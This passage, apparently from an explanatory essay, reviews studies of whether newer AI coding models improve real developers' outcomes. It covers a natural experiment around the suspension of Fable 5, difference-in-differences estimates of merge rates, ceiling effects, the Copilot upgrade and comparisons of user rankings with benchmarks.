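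*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests a way around this. Because new models have known release dates, researchers can compare the work people did just before an upgrade with the work they did just after. Hua did this for several upgrades and also studied a model change that no developer had chosen.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

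Most Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests to score code, as SWE-bench does. The developers and their projects stayed the same while the model they used changed, so the suspension was a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event decides who gets a treatment.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line with the model's name to the work it saves, and some developers copy that line into their pull requests. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July but never used Fable 5. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension and recovered only to 26.9% afterwards.

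### Difference-in-differences

Hua's main criterion was whether a developer's pull request was merged within seven days. Other things besides access to Fable 5 changed in the same weeks, including the July 4 holiday, so a *difference-in-differences* analysis uses the control group to estimate their effect. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell from 94% to 91% when they lost the model, while the control group's fell from 93% to 92% on the same days. One point of the three-point fall would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 is the remaining two points.

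Hua made this comparison for all the pull requests at once, using the equation

merged = developer + day + β₀·P0 + β₁·P1 + β₃·P3 + remainder

The left side is 1 if the pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. The developer term removes lasting differences between people, such as a habit of merging everything, and the day term removes whatever affected both groups on the same date. P0, P1 and P3 mark pull requests by Fable 5 users in the two weeks before the release, the three days of first access, and the two weeks after access returned, respectively. Each β is the difference in merge rate between its period and the suspension, after allowing for the other terms. Hua estimates the effect of access as the average of β₁ and β₃.

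The method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension. A false effect would require some other event that affected only Fable 5 users, began around June 12 and ended around July 1. β₀ tests the assumption. It should be close to zero because nobody had Fable 5 either before its release or during the suspension. It was −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That is compatible with zero, but also with the two groups' merge rates diverging by several points for reasons unrelated to Fable 5.

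### What changed when the model changed

The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers with access used the model for only some of their work, so Hua also estimated the effect for each pull request that used it. The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher in the two periods with access than in the suspension. Dividing the difference in merge rate by 0.54 gives an estimated effect of about 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

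A real effect should be larger when people use the model more. Hua's estimates for each period imply a gain of about 0.7 points in the first three days, when developers used Fable 5 for most of these pull requests, and 2.2 points in July, when they used it for about a quarter. The gain may have been larger in July because developers saved Fable 5 for the work where it helped most, but the intervals are wide and the pattern also looks like noise.

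The July model was also a weaker treatment. Subscribers could spend at most half their weekly limit on Fable 5 until July 7 and needed usage credits after that. Anthropic had also added a safety filter that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the relaunched model scored about 10 points lower on the coding benchmark APEX-SWE than in June, though still 9.5 points above Opus 4.8.

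The second analysis covers five upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between April and September 2026. Hua compared the pull requests of 1,208 developers in the week before each release, when they used the old model, with those in the week after, when they used the new one. The developers chose to switch, so this analysis is observational.

| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switching to a new model |
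|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Failed an automated check | No estimate | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged pull requests per week | No estimate | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate fell slightly after each of the five upgrades. None of these declines was statistically significant. Judging by the widths of their intervals, the upgrades from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and from Opus 4.8 to 5 account for about 85% of the weight in the pooled figure, and the Sonnet upgrade with the 18-point gain accounts for about 6%.

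### An outcome with little room to rise

In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. For 83.8% of these developers, every pull request was merged, so a better model could not raise their merge rate. This is a ceiling effect in the criterion, and it hides differences between models just as an easy benchmark does.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves. For 90%, no other account had approved the change, and the typical wait between opening and merging was under half an hour. Using these merges to measure quality is like judging a hiring test by employees' ratings of themselves. METR's maintainers, reviewing other people's changes, rejected about half of the AI code that had passed the tests, and an author in a hurry may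 not look as closely.

Hua also tried outcomes that had more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within one hour started at about 77% and barely changed. Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before the upgrade, switching changed the merge rate by −1.3 points relative to developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.3. Reversals of merged changes were too rare to analyze, at 17 out of 5,878 in the suspension data.

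The most useful evidence comes from the automated tests and builds that GitHub runs. The pull request's author doesn't decide the result, and about 19% of the pull requests that ran them failed at least one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The failure rate stayed almost the same after the upgrades. However, tests and builds can fail because of faults in a project's setup, and many projects test only part of their code.

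### Benefits the study could have missed

Hua measured a 1.4-point rise in the merge rate, close to what SWE-Bench Pro scores would suggest. Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the benchmark's tasks and Fable 5 failed 20.0%, which is 35% fewer. About 8% of the pull requests that Fable 5 users opened during the suspension stayed unmerged. If Fable 5 also reduced the number of unmerged pull requests by 35%, using it for everything would raise the merge rate by 2.9 points, and using it as often as they actually did would raise it by about 1.5 points.

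The suspension data therefore fit a benefit as large as the benchmark implies about as well as they fit no benefit. The lack of statistical significance doesn't rule out an effect, because when 92% of changes succeed anyway, even a substantial reduction in failures is only a few percentage points.

The upgrade data are harder to reconcile with a proportional benefit. With the upgrades weighted as in Hua's pooled estimate, the new models failed about 28% fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the old ones. Before the upgrades, 5% of pull requests went unmerged, so a 28% reduction would raise the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, but Hua's interval ends at +0.2. The same reduction would cut the share of pull requests with failed checks by about 5 points, but its interval extends only to a cut of 1.4. These calculations assume that failures in real projects have the same causes as failures on the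 benchmark, which may not be true. Pull requests can also go unmerged because developers change their plans and abandon working code.

The merge-rate result also depends on whether each pull request or each developer counts equally. With pull requests counted equally, subtracting the change among people who didn't switch gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9). With developers counted equally, the estimate is 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5), and a gain of 1.4 is possible again. In the suspension data, giving each developer equal weight produced a gain of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1) among all the pull requests the developers opened, whether or not they named a model. That was the only statistically significant result among Hua's alternative estimates of the effect of access.

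Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half could fully hand over only 0 to 20% of their work, and they mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check. A better model could also have had the same merge rate as its predecessor if developers had given it harder tasks. Hua found no sign of harder tasks in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features, but these are rough measures, since a subtle bug can take one line to describe.

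A benefit could also be saved time. A developer using Opus 4.8 might spend an extra half hour correcting its code before opening the pull request, then merge it. The merge rate would not change, and the delay would show up only if it reduced the number of merged pull requests by enough to detect. Hua's interval for that number includes gains of up to 10%.

Hua contrasts the result with Merali's finding that people finished set tasks about 8% faster for each year of model progress. The two are compatible because Anthropic's upgrades in 2026 came only about two months apart. Two months of progress at Merali's rate would save about 1.4% of a developer's time, which is too small a gain for Hua's data to detect.

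Another weakness is that only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. During the suspension, only 84 of the 297 Fable 5 users opened a pull request with a Claude line, and the developers may have given other work to other companies' agents. Hua repeated the analysis on all of their pull requests and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 accounted for only 14% of that work in the first three days and 2% in July, so even a large benefit would barely have changed the result.

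Google's data on its own staff has a similar problem, because Google had hired few people with low scores. In Hua's data, the tasks and their outcomes vary too little, because developers kept back work they didn't trust an agent to do, and almost all the rest was merged whichever model they used. Benchmark scores might still predict success on the tasks developers kept back.

Pearson's correction can't recover that relation, because performance can't keep rising with the score when most developers already merge everything. Researchers would have to give both models the harder tasks to measure it. But the restricted result is the relevant one for a company whose programmers delegate routine work, and it suggests the company would lose few merges by staying with a cheaper, older model.

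### The 2022 Copilot upgrade

An earlier model upgrade seems to have had a clearer effect. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) studied GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as programmers typed. When Copilot launched in October 2021, it supported the programming language Python but not R. The underlying model could handle R, but GitHub left R out for business reasons, so R projects could serve as a control group.

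The researchers matched 1,187 Python packages (reusable pieces of software) with as many R packages and counted *commits*, or saved changes to a project. In their main estimate, Copilot's launch led to about 40% more commits in Python packages than there would otherwise have been. GitHub's upgrade of the model in June 2022 was associated with another 2.1 commits per package each quarter, beyond the roughly 5.6 from the original launch. Packages averaged 17.2 commits a quarter before Copilot, so the gain from the upgrade was about 12% of that level.

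Most of the increase was in commits that added no new function. Yeverechyahu and colleagues used an AI model to classify commits by their descriptions, and found that maintenance work rose by a further 0.9 commits after the upgrade. New development rose by 0.3, which was not statistically significant. They think AI helps more when existing code defines the problem.

These gains might not have come from the better model. Copilot was in a limited technical preview for its first three quarters, and it became widely available in the same month as the upgrade. If more Python programmers started using it that summer, commits would have risen even with the old model. Comparing Python with R can't separate the two explanations, because R got neither the upgrade nor the new users. The comparison is good evidence that Copilot increased activity, but much weaker evidence that the upgrade did.

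Commit counts have no upper limit, so they could show an effect that merge rates would miss, but they measure activity more than finished work. The study also didn't compare the two models' benchmark scores, so even a real upgrade effect would not show how well scores predict gains.

### Slower changes in how people work

Developers may need time to discover what a new model can do. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of 500 companies using the code editor Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, a period with two major model releases. Messages per user rose 44%. At first people did more work of similar difficulty, and they began giving the models more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages rose 22% and high-complexity messages rose 68%.

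If that delay is typical, Hua's one-week windows after each upgrade were too short to catch the main benefit. But Cursor sells the editor, and more messages don't necessarily mean more finished work. The increase could also partly reflect product improvements or users' growing experience with agents.

Larger changes in tools have had larger effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone. It compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because current non-adopters might be using AI privately. Commits rose 40% with autocomplete and 180% with all three generations. The effects grew around the dates of major model launches, but software releases rose only 30%.

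Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. A stronger model may therefore increase the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the models, because each generation of tools also changed what the software could do without supervision. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes an earlier study of Cursor, in which companies merged 39% more pull requests after an agent became the editor's default. This is far more than the 2.4% Hua found for new models, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the tool.

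### Ranking models by what users accept

All the studies of upgrades compare only a few models each, too few to calculate a validity coefficient. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten. Its free code editor add-on showed programmers two suggestions from different models, in random order, and recorded which one they accepted. Over three months, 1,642 people made 11,604 choices while doing their own work.

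Chi and colleagues found that the resulting ranking had rank correlations of between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, was 0.62 for coding questions. Small models in particular did better on the benchmarks than with programmers.

This is the most direct evidence that benchmark rankings can fail in everyday use, but it covers only ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. All ten were also among the best available at the time, so range restriction would weaken any observed correlation.

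Most of the suggestions had to fill a gap in the middle of existing code, which chat models had not learned to do. By presenting the task differently, the researchers raised one model's score on a gap-filling test from 7.4% to 49%. A model's rank in the editor therefore also depended partly on a skill that the benchmarks didn't test and partly on the researchers' instructions. The programmers typically took seven seconds to choose, which is long enough to see whether a suggestion fitted the next few lines but probably not to find a subtle bug.
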